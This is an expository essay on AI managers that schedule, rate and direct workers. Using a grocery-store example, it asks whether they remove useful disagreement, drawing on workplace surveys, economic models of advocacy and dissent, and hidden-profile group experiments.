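# AI Managers and Productive Disagreement in Organizations

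## What an AI manager decides and what disagreement does for a team

An AI manager is software that directs people or other software agents. They are expected to follow its decisions, whether or not a human formally approves them. It assigns tasks, sets working hours, rates performance and settles priorities. Supervisors used to make these decisions, and staff could argue with them. Researchers disagree about whether organizations lose anything of value when the arguing stops.

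Suppose a grocery store supervisor schedules two people for an early Tuesday shift, because Tuesdays are quiet, and posts the draft on Thursday. Three employees object. A stock clerk says the dairy delivery has moved from Wednesday to Tuesday. A cashier says the lift at the loading dock keeps sticking, which doubles the unloading time. The third employee hates early starts and complains about them at length. The supervisor adds another person to the shift and tells the third employee to accept the early start. Dealing with the objections takes the supervisor twenty-five minutes.

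When software draws up the schedule, it forecasts sales from past receipts, matches the forecast with employees' contracts and availability, and sends the shifts to their phones at noon on Thursday. The store manager can change a shift but has to enter a reason, and head office counts the changes. If the software assigns two people to Tuesday, the clerk who knows about the delivery can still write to the manager, but he can also tap a button to swap the shift with a colleague, which takes ten seconds and spares him the morning. If he swaps, the delivery still arrives, and nobody who could have added a third person has heard about it. The late riser's complaints also go unheard, which most of the store would consider an improvement.

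Coordination decisions settle who does what, when, in what order and with which resources, such as how many people work on Tuesday morning and which ones. Algorithmic management is the broad practice of using software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. It includes even a time clock that collects data without directing anyone. "AI manager" is a narrower term that depends on how free people are to depart from the system's output. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) classed workplace systems as managers where institutions expected staff to follow the output and required justification for departing from it. Even a recommendation can therefore manage people if it is followed unless somebody makes a case against it.

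### From ride-hailing apps to agents that hire

The term "algorithmic management" comes from research on ride-hailing. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, as well as driver forums and company posts. The apps matched drivers with passengers, showed drivers where prices were rising, and tracked their ratings and acceptance rates, so a few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Drivers had 15 seconds to accept a request and could decline only by letting the time run out. Declining lowered their acceptance rate, and a low rate could lead to a review or removal from the platform.

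Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied Uber drivers' experiences for nine months and concluded that the company's control over them rested on imbalances of information and power. One driver, who kept track of where other cars were, received a request from more than ten minutes away when three cars should have been waiting close to the passenger. The driver concluded that the matching had gone wrong and ignored the request. The researchers could not tell whether this was an error or whether there was a legitimate reason that the app did not display. But the acceptance rate is the number of accepted requests divided by the number sent, so ignoring a request because of a suspected fault lowered the rate as much as ignoring one to take a coffee break. Other drivers accepted distant requests without complaint when they could see why they had received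 them.

The idea soon spread beyond ride-hailing. The review essay *Algorithmic Management* gives much of the credit for this to a 2020 article by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, who sorted the software's functions into direction, evaluation and discipline and documented them in workplaces well beyond the platforms. In 2021 Wood added a scale of automation. Under "conditional" automation, human managers step in when the software prompts them. Under "high" automation, the software can run without them, and under "full" automation, they cannot intervene. Most systems are conditional, and ride-hailing is a rare example of high automation.

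That does not necessarily mean AI managers are rare as well, because a human in the chain may have little to decide. The essay cites Briken and Taylor's finding that at Amazon "management consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". In the grocery store, a manager who approves every schedule without reading it adds only a signature.

Estimates of how common AI management is depend heavily on the definition and on who answers. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of those in the United States said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. Under the survey's broad definition, a tool that tracks working time is enough to count, and many of the tools don't use AI.

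Surveys of workers come closer to measuring coordination decisions, and their figures are much lower. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's in-house research service, reports that algorithms set the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocate the tasks of 21%. The underlying survey covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states (European Commission, 2025). Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which presents a 2024 survey by another EU agency, reports 10% for schedules and 16% for tasks. That survey asked whether a computer program decides these things "to a large or some extent", and the difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

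It is harder to establish whether such systems leave people less say. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) used the Joint Research Centre's data and found that workers tend to have less discretion when software directs how they carry out tasks and how fast. This is an association, and the causation could run the other way, since firms may first automate jobs that already left little room for judgment.

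Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since let the software do more. An agent built on one reads and writes ordinary messages, so it can interview an applicant or answer a complaint. Luna, an AI agent that runs the San Francisco shop Andon Market, hired the staff and made mistakes with their schedules, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported. By August 2026, Luna had dismissed one of them, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). For disagreement, an agent's ability to read may matter more than its ability to fire. A conventional scheduling program has no field for "the dairy truck comes on Tuesdays now", but a language-model agent can read that sentence and act on it.

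### Kinds of conflict, and ways of objecting

Team researchers usually distinguish four kinds of conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, such as whether the early shift should prioritize full shelves or short lines at the register. Process conflict is about how to get the work done and who does which part, such as who unloads the dairy. Relationship conflict is personal friction, as when the clerk and the cashier cannot stand each other. Status conflict is a contest over rank, such as whose opinion counts most on the loading dock. A single remark can involve several of these. The clerk's remark about the delivery is about process, but it starts a task conflict if the supervisor thinks full shelves matter less than the wage bill, and a status conflict if the supervisor takes it as a challenge to their authority.

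This makes it harder to apply research on team conflict to AI managers. Disagreements about coordination are mostly process conflict, while the hope that argument improves decisions applies mainly to task conflict, so a team that benefits from debating what its product should do may not benefit from debating who works on Saturday.

Conflict requires at least two parties, but an objection can exist long before any conflict begins. Dissent means holding or stating a view that differs from the one the group or its manager favors. Voice is a suggestion, concern or objection, invited or not, that an employee addresses to someone who can act on it. Dissent and voice often overlap, but either can occur without the other. An employee who grumbles about the schedule in the break room is dissenting without exercising voice. Proposing a better delivery checklist is voice, even when everyone approves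 and there is no dissent.

Contestation means challenging a decision through a channel that can change it. Many feedback forms don't qualify because they can't change the decision. In the Eurofound survey, 26% of workers said a computer program decides some elements of their work. Only a little over half of them, 15% of all respondents, reported a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with automated decisions.

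Oversight is the ability of the people responsible for the system to see what it decides and to stop or correct it. An override is a decision by a worker or supervisor to depart from the system's output. People can override the system often without anyone contesting it. For example, a supervisor who quietly calls in a third person every Tuesday solves that day's staffing problem but leaves the forecast at two.

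Whether people speak up depends partly on psychological safety, the belief that nobody will punish them for it or hold it against them later. If the clerk objects, he alone faces an irritated boss and perhaps worse shifts next month, while the whole store shares the benefit. People who expect such consequences keep quiet, and to the supervisor their silence looks just like agreement. A psychologically safe team need not be harmonious, and its members may argue more than those of a frightened team because they risk less by doing so.

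An AI manager could make staff feel more or less safe to disagree. Software has no pride to wound, but it may store every complaint next to a performance score, and staff may not know who reads the file. Workers who feel perfectly safe may also stay silent because speaking up would change nothing. A study that measured only psychological safety would miss this second reason for silence.

### The case for letting software coordinate

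Advocates of AI coordination point out that human coordination is ordinarily slow, varies with the supervisor's mood, and rewards persistence. A supervisor who listens to arguments can also be pressured. In another store, the late riser would have worn the supervisor down, and someone quieter would have taken the early shift. Software can apply the same rule to everyone.

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use such tools said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, though this is a self-assessment. They credited more information, greater speed and more autonomy. US managers commonly believed that the tools reduce favoritism and other bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern, most often (28%) that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision.

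Some evidence also suggests that AI reduces the time people spend coordinating. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI, reports that software developers who adopt the technology shift time from project management and coordination to core technical work. These developers used AI as a tool, so the finding supports the promise of less overhead but doesn't show what happens when AI gives the directions.

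Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argues forcefully for automating some business decisions in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an excerpt from his 2026 book. He writes that companies built their hierarchies around the limits of human communication. One person could not manage a thousand, so firms added layers of middle managers to pass information along. Data now travels up the chain, where people summarize it, put it on slides and debate it, and by the time a decision comes back down, the market has moved. He calls this "structural debt". In decisions about prices, supply routes or customer queries, he argues, the human need to call a meeting or build consensus "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck". He wants these decisions to work like the emergency brake in a modern car, which acts before the driver has noticed the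 hazard.

Cheek would leave decisions to people where handing them to AI could do harm. He also warns of a "reliability tax": when a firm first deploys an agent, checking its output can take longer than doing the task, and work gets slower and riskier before it gets faster.

The excerpt argues by analogy, without measurements, and the analogy is weakest where disagreement matters. An automatic brake is better than a driver because its sensors detect what the driver misses, but in the grocery store the clerk has information that the software lacks. Calling a meeting is slow, but the clerk would have mentioned the truck there. The value of a delay therefore depends on how often someone in the room knows something that would change the decision, and how often that person says it. Cheek could fairly reply, from his own account of hierarchy, that if each layer of management summarizes what it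 hears, the clerk's remark might never have reached anyone with the power to act on it. In that case, a human chain of command is a poor standard for judging software.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The worry that AI managers remove useful disagreement contains four claims, and any of them could turn out true while others turn out false.

- Disagreement brings out information that the decision-maker lacks, and the improvement in decisions is worth more than the time and ill will that arguing costs.
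- People disagree less, or less usefully, when an AI manager makes coordination decisions than when a human does.
- The AI manager does not obtain the missing information by other means.
- Organizations can design the system, and the work around it, so that useful disagreement survives.

Laboratory experiments are a good way to test the claim about information, because the experimenter can give each member of a group a different fact and observe whether they share what they know. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile, meaning that the group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. The Tuesday shift is a small example, since one person knows about the new delivery day and another knows about the faulty lift.

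To find out whether AI managers reduce disagreement, researchers need to compare them with real human managers, many of whom hear no objections either. A fall in complaints after a firm installs the software proves little by itself. Complaints could fall because staff are frightened or resigned, or because their schedules have improved.

Progress in AI most directly affects whether the system can get the information some other way. If the store connected the supplier's delivery calendar to the scheduling software, the clerk's objection would be redundant. A language-model agent could also message him on Wednesday to ask whether anything had changed. It is less clear how either method would uncover a fact that nobody had thought to record or ask about, and unprompted objections are valuable largely because they sometimes contain such facts.

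An AI manager that ends arguments helps a team when those arguments do more harm than good. When disagreement is useful, possible ways to preserve it range from adding a comment box beside the shift-swap button to appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favored option regardless of their own view. A comment box is easy to add, but it helps workers on Tuesday's early shift only if someone who can change the schedule reads their comments before then.

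## Models of why disagreement carries information and what it costs

Economists have modeled when an objection is worth the time it takes to hear. Their models show which assumptions the answer depends on, though they leave out temper and friendship, and most predate AI management.

### Facts that one person holds

In the simplest model, the value of the clerk's remark about the dairy delivery is the probability that it changes the schedule, times the benefit of the change, minus the time it takes to hear him out. If the supervisor was already going to put three people on Tuesday, the remark has no value even though it is true.

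An objection can be informative even before anyone explains it. If a clerk and a supervisor want the same result, reason equally well and start from the same assumptions, they can disagree only because one of them knows something the other doesn't. So if the clerk says two people won't be enough for the Tuesday shift, the supervisor has a reason to ask why. The objection is weaker evidence when the two want different things, because a clerk who wants to sleep late may also object to the shift.

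Experiments with hidden profiles show that groups often fail to pool what their members know. Sometimes nobody in the group has the needed information yet, and someone has to get it by phoning the supplier or counting pallets, which most people would rather not do.

### Why opponents search harder

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can help to have partisans search for evidence, as courts do. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument concisely, and the argument also applies to the grocery store.

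Suppose head office is deciding whether to add staff on Tuesdays, cut staff, or leave staffing unchanged. An analyst can spend one day looking for evidence that supports adding staff and another looking for evidence that supports cutting, and each search succeeds with probability 0.6. Head office changes staffing only if the evidence is all on one side, because evidence on both sides cancels out and has the same result as finding nothing. Head office can easily verify its decision but not the quality of the evidence, so it pays a bonus only when staffing changes.

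An analyst who makes one search earns the bonus 60% of the time. An analyst who makes both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so the second day of work lowers the analyst's expected pay. More generally, if each search succeeds with probability x, the second one changes the chance of a bonus by x(1 − 2x), which is negative when x is above one half.

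Suppose the floor manager earns a bonus if staffing rises and the finance officer earns one if it falls. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time, and neither can earn it without searching. If each values the effort of a search at K, a bonus of K/0.24 is enough to get both to search. Head office hears both sides because it gives each person a reason to argue for one, instead of asking either to be balanced.

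Part of this argument applies only to people. An AI agent told to look for evidence on both sides has no bonus to protect, so it may not need an opponent. The problem could return if developers trained the agent by rewarding it for changing decisions, regardless of the evidence it found.

Using advocates also costs money. In a model by Beniers and his coauthors, the search runs over two periods. If the floor manager finds evidence early, the finance officer can no longer win and can at best restore the status quo. To keep the finance officer searching, head office must also pay when the status quo is kept, so it sometimes pays people who found nothing. Having the advocates take turns reduces these payments, but the decision then comes later or rests on less evidence.

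Adding more opponents can even reduce the search for information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that experts' efforts can substitute for one another, so each does less when others are also looking. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) gave one reason in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*. When only one interest group covers a topic and it says nothing, the decision-maker suspects it of hiding inconvenient findings. The group investigates to avoid that suspicion. If two opposed groups cover the same topic, either might be hiding something, so the decision-maker can infer less from silence and both groups have less reason to investigate. Groups on the same side also do less, because each can rely on the other to investigate.

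These results fit with *Advocates* better than they first appear to, because Dewatripont and Tirole gave each advocate a separate cause to investigate. For a workplace, the results support making one person responsible for deliveries and another for equipment, rather than asking everyone to comment on everything. They also suggest that staff who believe an AI manager checks deliveries may stop checking them, and the store would then lose a source of information even though nobody had discouraged staff from speaking up.

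People can have a reason to search for evidence even without a bonus. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision-maker who want the same outcome but start with different views about how to achieve it. The adviser searches harder than a like-minded one would, partly in the hope of changing the decision-maker's mind and partly because reporting no evidence looks suspicious. The adviser can't fake evidence but can withhold it, and one who disagrees withholds some of the evidence against their own view. A small difference of opinion causes almost no concealment but still noticeably increases effort, so the decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees a little.

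That benefit disappears if the decision-maker hands the decision to the adviser, who then has nobody to persuade. By the same logic, it should also disappear if the decision-maker can't be persuaded. For example, a clerk has little reason to collect delivery notes if they can't change the schedule.

### Decisions that other people have to carry out

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organization in which disagreement improves decisions even if the person who disagrees has no information. An informed person chooses a project, and another person, who may know nothing about its merits, has to carry it out. Both like some projects for their own sake.

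Suppose the supervisor loves full shelves, but the sales figures support shortening the lines at the register. Including this personal taste, the supervisor values a well-executed shelf plan at 10 and a well-executed register plan at 8. A crew that shares the taste will work hard on the shelves regardless of the sales figures, so the supervisor can follow it. A crew that prefers the register plan and sees no good reason for the shelf plan might put only 60% effort into the shelves. The shelf plan is then worth 6 to the supervisor, who chooses the register plan instead.

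The crew doesn't have to say anything for this to work, because the supervisor anticipates the half-hearted effort. If the crew members know that indulging a favorite plan would backfire on the supervisor, they can infer that an unwelcome plan probably has good evidence behind it, and work harder on it than they otherwise would. The drawback is that people sometimes have to carry out projects they dislike, which lowers their motivation.

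This restraint on managers depends on workers being able to withhold effort, so it is weaker where software dictates each motion and its pace. It may also fail because a scheduling program that minimizes payroll will not produce the schedule that is easiest to defend to the staff unless somebody has built the staff's likely effort into its objective.

### When an AI asks workers what they know

*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models what happens when an AI collects the facts. Two regional managers each have to adjust their operations. Each privately knows whether local conditions call for an increase or a decrease, and whether they favor a stronger or a weaker response than headquarters does. An AI assistant that serves the firm's objective has the overall forecast, which determines how large the adjustment should be.

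The firm first commits to a rule for how much of the forecast the AI will disclose. The AI makes its announcement, each manager sends a report, and the AI passes both reports on unchanged. Each manager then chooses an action. A manager's loss is

(1 − γ)(own action − own preferred action)² + γ(own action − coworker's action)²

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much coordination matters. The firm's loss is similar, but it measures the actions against the firm's own targets. Because the managers keep control of their actions, the assistant is a go-between and falls short of being an AI manager. Its difficulty in getting candid reports would carry over to one.

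Better processing doesn't solve that difficulty. If a manager who wants a strong response and one who wants a mild response send the same report, the AI can't tell them apart. It would need another source of information, such as a record of what the manager did last time.

Whether the two managers send the same report depends on what the AI has told them. Suppose γ is 0.2 and, in suitable units, the firm's ideal adjustment equals the forecast, a strong-response manager wants one unit more, and a mild-response manager wants one unit less. A coworker then moves by only a sixth of the target a manager reports, so everyone is tempted to exaggerate.

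If the forecast is 1.3, a mild-response manager wants an adjustment of 0.3 and wants the coworker to make the same one. An honest report moves the coworker to 0.05 on average, which is 0.25 too low. Posing as a strong-response manager, with a target of 2.3, moves the coworker to about 0.38, which is only 0.08 too high, so the manager does better by lying. If the forecast is 1.1, the manager wants an adjustment of 0.1. An honest report then leaves the coworker about 0.08 too low, while the lie overshoots by 0.25, so honesty is the better choice. Lying becomes better once the forecast exceeds 1.2, or in general (1 + γ) times the size of the personal bias, in the same units.

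The firm therefore loses candid reports about preferences if the AI announces a precise forecast above 1.2. In one example, where the forecast lies between 1.01 and 1.35, the best policy is for the AI to announce the exact figure unless it falls between about 1.10 and 1.30, and in that case to reveal only that it is within those bounds. The average there is 1.2, just low enough for the managers to keep reporting honestly.

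The firm wants to know managers' preferences only when γ, the importance of coordination, is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Above that level, managers who know each other's preferences accommodate them, and both move further from what the firm wants. The firm then does better to publish the whole forecast and settle for reports about local conditions.

Managers make those factual reports honestly as long as both want to move in the direction that local conditions call for. They can misreport when their private interests favor the opposite direction. Sinchaisri and Wang found that, in such cases, it can help for the AI to ask for the manager's report before disclosing its forecast. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the AI will disclose only whether it is in the upper or lower half. A mild-response manager who learns that it is in the lower half before reporting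 has a reason to misstate local conditions. If the AI asks first, the manager has to allow for both possibilities, and honesty is the better choice. An AI scheduler could do the same by asking the clerk about Tuesday before showing him the draft.

Most of the gain from such an assistant comes from sharing the forecast. In one comparison, with γ at 0.3 and managers who agree on the direction, full disclosure cut the firm's loss by about 3.3%, and the best selective disclosure cut it by only about another 0.07%. Selective disclosure gained more, 4.9% at γ = 0.9, when managers could want opposite things and coordination mattered a great deal, but it raised the workers' own losses by about 3.7%. Under weak coordination, too, the firm's best policy can leave workers worse off than if they had talked directly without the forecast, so they might reasonably refuse to use the assistant.

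Workers in the model lie when it benefits them, but the model assumes they can send reports without effort or fear of punishment. It also assumes that workers settle on whichever possible pattern of reporting is best for the firm. Both assumptions make communication look easier than it is in a store where complaints are kept on file.

### What silence costs in hours

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much silence could matter. Three workers see each plan, and each independently notices any given error with probability 0.6. All three miss it with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so if everyone who notices an error speaks up, they catch 93.6% of errors. If workers report only 30% of the errors they notice, each reports a given error with probability 0.18, and the share they catch falls to 1 − 0.82³, or 44.9%.

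An AI could make up the difference by catching errors itself. It would have to find about 88% of the errors no worker reported, because it could miss only 0.064/0.551, or about 12%, of them. That may be realistic for double bookings and bad arithmetic. But if half of the unreported errors depended on facts that appear in no record, like the sticking lift, even an AI that found all the others would raise the total share caught to only 72%.

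If 50 of 1,000 plans contain an error and each missed error wastes 40 hours, full candor saves about 975 hours compared with the quieter workplace. Speaking up is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than about 58 person-minutes of discussion per plan. Managers easily forget to count everyone's time. The grocery supervisor spent 25 minutes on objections. If the three employees came one at a time, the discussions took 50 person-minutes, just within the limit. If all four had met together for 25 minutes, they would have used 100.

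The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Hours saved per 1,000 plans | Break-even discussion per plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 975 | 58 minutes |
| An AI independently catches half of all errors | 487 | 29 minutes |
| Each error is visible to all three workers or to none | 412 | 25 minutes |
| In the quiet workplace, all who notice speak or none do | 1,310 | 79 minutes |
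| Workers raise false alarms, which take two hours each to check | 626 | 38 minutes |

Correlation can change the result in either direction. Three workers with the same training may overlook the same things, in which case they catch only 60% of errors even if they are perfectly candid. Silence can also be correlated. If the whole crew is afraid of the same manager, nobody makes up for the person who keeps quiet, and workers in the quiet workplace catch only 28% of errors. An AI's mistakes may also overlap with the workers', which would make it a weaker substitute than its overall accuracy suggests.

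The false-alarm row assumes that each worker wrongly suspects 10% of sound plans, and that the same 30% speak up in the quiet workplace. Because sound plans are common, full candor catches 24 more errors but also raises about 174 more false alarms. If checking a false alarm took more than about five and a half hours, full candor would use more time than it saved, even if speaking up took no time.

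### When to end the argument

Under the original assumptions, hearing from one worker is worth 72 minutes per plan. A second worker adds 29 minutes to that value and a third adds only about 12, because the first two have usually caught the error already. A manager who stops after two opinions may therefore be sensible rather than closed-minded, unless the third person knows about something the others never see.

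Self-interest lowers the value of an objection further. With errors in 5% of plans and false alarms as above, one worker's objection raises the probability of an error to 24%. If the worker also objects to 40% of all plans for private reasons, an objection raises it to only 8%. The supervisor who hears out the late riser every Thursday spends a lot of time for very little information. But the same worker may also notice that the dairy has moved, and a manager or program that has learned to discount the worker's complaints will discount that warning too.

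Urgency alone can justify postponing debate. If half an hour of debate keeps a crew of ten waiting, it uses five hours of working time to protect against an expected loss of less than one hour. The manager should decide and hear the objection afterward, when it can still improve next week's plan.

*Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) showed that cutting debate short can improve decisions as well as save time. In its model, two committee members each have an idea. An idea is good with probability α and worth v to everyone. Otherwise it is mediocre and worth nothing. Each member also gains a private benefit, b, if the committee adopts their idea. When b exceeds αv, members prefer their own mediocre idea to a colleague's untested one. For example, if v is 10 and α is 0.5, αv is 5, so a private benefit of 6 is enough to make members oversell a mediocre idea.

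If the committee investigates enough to learn the truth with probability d, each member's payoff falls by kd²/2, where k is higher for complex or urgent problems. If knowing the truth is worth V to whoever decides, the best d is V/k, capped at 1, so doubling the urgency halves the amount of discussion worth having.

Under majority rule, the two people proposing ideas both lobby for them regardless of merit. The committee spends more time investigating, and when the investigation is inconclusive, it often adopts a mediocre idea. If one of the two is the leader, the leader's idea becomes the default, and the colleague gains little by challenging it unless their own idea is clearly better. As a result, only good challenges remain. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet reached a similar conclusion by a different argument: when presenting facts is costly, a decision-maker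 can sometimes do better by barring one side from reporting.

In Dessein's model, a leader's default discourages weak objections, and it works because a clearly better idea can still overturn it. An AI manager's schedule is also a default and could discourage weak objections in the same way. But if workers can't change the schedule whatever evidence they present, they stop raising good objections too.

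When private interests are strong and problems are complex, Dessein's leader investigates too little and clings to mediocre ideas, and majority rule works better. An independent moderator can improve decisions further by setting how much discussion there will be while the leader keeps the final decision. Dessein calls this a "right to voice". In the grocery store, a person outside the scheduling system could decide which objections deserve a hearing. A moderator doesn't always help, because when problems are simple and conflicts of interest are moderate, the leader investigates more than a neutral moderator would, and the prospect of that scrutiny keeps colleagues from pushing their mediocre ideas.

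## Experiments on dissent and hidden information in human groups

In many economic models of disagreement, people withhold facts because they benefit from doing so. Psychologists have found that groups also overlook facts when everyone wants the same outcome. They usually study this with hidden profiles, which are tasks that a group can solve only if its members pool what they know.

### Three people and two candidates

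Suppose the grocery store needs a receiving supervisor, and the stock clerk, a cashier and the floor manager have to choose between Dana and Marcus. The table shows what each of the three knows. It follows a layout in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, and all the facts are equally important.

| | All three know | Only the clerk knows | Only the cashier knows | Only the floor manager knows |
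|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Against: has never led a team; lives an hour away; can't work Sundays | For: worked on a dairy dock for two years; drives a forklift | For: stays calm with angry customers; learns new systems quickly | For: cut spoilage by a third at her last store; passed the food safety exam |
| Marcus | For: has five years at the store; gets on with the staff; can start on Monday | Against: signs for deliveries without counting them; leaves pallets in the aisles | Against: often arrives late; argues with customers | Against: failed the food safety exam twice; has applied for a job elsewhere |

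The clerk knows two points in Dana's favor and three against her, and three in Marcus's favor and two against him, so he prefers Marcus. The cashier and the floor manager each know some different facts, but in the same numbers, so they prefer Marcus too. Together, the three know six points for Dana and three against her, and three for Marcus and six against him.

All three people would vote for Marcus, and averaging their opinions would also favor him. Only sharing facts can change that result. Each person starts with Marcus two points ahead, and every fact a colleague adds cuts his lead by one, so three of the colleagues' eight facts are enough to change someone's mind. But because all three already agree on Marcus, they have little reason to keep talking.

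### Groups with scattered facts

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced this kind of experiment. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight attractive attributes, and the other two had four each. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers spread the facts across the group, so that each member saw only two of the eight attractive attributes, 18% did.

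The students knew that their colleagues might have information they lacked, but discussion didn't help them identify the best candidate. Among those with partial information, about 23% favored that candidate before the discussion and about 19% afterward. They also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, but they had known most of these from the start.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups choose the best candidate. In some groups, they gave all four members facts that favored the same inferior candidate. In others, they gave two members facts that favored one inferior candidate and two members facts that favored the other. The groups with conflicting facts did no better. Of these, 12% chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose facts pointed the same way, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both kinds of groups,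 all seven that chose the best candidate included at least two people who had favored that candidate before the discussion.

This was a weak test of disagreement because the researchers controlled what people read but not which preferences they formed. By a later calculation, at most 15 of the 57 groups began with the pattern of preferences that the facts were meant to produce.

The main finding has held up better. One objection is that "best" was partly a matter of taste, since a third of the students who read all the facts still preferred another candidate. To address this, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each attribute a numerical rating and paid participants for choosing the candidate with the best ratings. Their groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

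### Separating disagreement from being right

Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, studied the effect of preferences people actually held. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups that started in agreement found the best candidate, and only 5% of those with a lone dissenter did. When all three members preferred different candidates, half of the groups found the best one.

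When three group members each prefer a different one of the three candidates, one of them must prefer the best candidate. The groups may have succeeded because that member was right, and the disagreement itself may have contributed nothing.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved this problem by adding a fourth candidate, so that all three members could prefer different candidates and all be wrong. They also asked for each person's private preference before forming the groups, so they could choose the mix of opinions in each.

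The task was to hire a pilot for long-distance flights. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each participant saw only some of these attributes: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. In pretests, 87% of students who saw all the attributes picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who saw only some.

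Participants memorized their fact sheets, handed them in and then talked with no time limit until they all agreed. They knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them held some facts the others lacked. Members of successful groups entered a raffle for music vouchers. The researchers analyzed 135 groups.

| What the members knew and preferred before talking | Groups that chose the best candidate |
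|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 100% |
| Partial facts; all preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Partial facts; two preferred one wrong candidate and the third preferred another | 28% |
| Partial facts; each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Partial facts; two preferred the same wrong candidate and the third preferred the best | 65% |
| Partial facts; all disagreed and one preferred the best | 59% |

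An objector can therefore help a group even when the objector is wrong. When every member started out wrong, 12 of the 46 groups whose members disagreed found the best candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 whose members agreed. This is the most fragile result in the experiment. If one fewer of those 46 groups had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

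Having a member who preferred the best candidate made a larger difference, and 26 of 42 such groups chose that candidate. These members knew no more than their colleagues and couldn't prove their case alone, and in many of the groups they were outvoted two to one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that the groups found the proof by combining their members' facts. But the researchers could not randomly assign who preferred the best candidate, and people who did so on thin evidence may also have been better at weighing or presenting evidence.

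The amount of disagreement made no difference to the decisions. Groups with one dissenter succeeded 44% of the time, and groups in which everyone disagreed succeeded 43% of the time.

Disagreement also made discussions longer. Groups whose members were all wrong but disagreed with one another talked for about ten minutes longer than groups that agreed, or 31 person-minutes for a group of three. Given the difference in success rates, each additional correct decision took a little under three hours of people's time. That is little time to spend on hiring a pilot, but a lot for staffing a single shift.

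### The two processes that dissent interrupts

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, propose a model in which two processes keep groups from solving hidden profiles. One is premature preference negotiation, in which members compare their favorites and settle on one before they have examined the facts. In one of the pilot-hiring groups that started in agreement, the members named their favorite, found that they agreed, and finished without mentioning a single fact.

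The other is discussion bias, which can arise even if nobody is unfair. If each of three people mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4, a fact that only one person knows comes up 40% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). In the pilot experiment, groups mentioned 79% of the facts that everyone knew and 55% of those that only one person knew. They also repeated the shared facts more often. People add to the imbalance by bringing up and repeating facts that support their own choice more than facts that count against it. In the grocery store, everyone would hear about Dana's Sundays, but her experience on the dairy dock might never come up.

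When members disagree, they can't settle the matter just by saying which option each prefers, so they have to give reasons. In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts, against 54% for groups that agreed, and talked for 26 minutes instead of 15. They also divided their attention more evenly between both kinds of information, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means equal attention, while groups that agreed scored 0.63.

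Schulz-Hardt and colleagues then tested whether these differences explained the better decisions. Groups that disagreed talked more about the best candidate, even when none of their members preferred that candidate. Once they controlled for this, disagreement no longer predicted success.

To find out why these groups talked more about the best candidate, the researchers measured how intense and how biased the rest of the discussion was. Including talk about the best candidate would have made the reasoning circular. Intensity, a combination of length, facts mentioned and repetition, explained the difference. Lower bias explained a smaller part and added nothing once the analysis included intensity. The researchers still suspect that groups need discussion that is both intense and balanced, because in earlier experiments more intense discussion alone had not improved decisions. They did not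 randomly assign groups to have intense or balanced discussions, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

Better discussion doesn't always lead to the best answer. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested individuals instead of groups. Participants read their own partial information and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up, but they still hardly ever found the best answer. People tend to find facts that support their preference more credible and important than facts that contradict it. The cashier could hear everything the clerk knows about Marcus and still decide that uncounted deliveries are unimportant.

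### Facts before favorites

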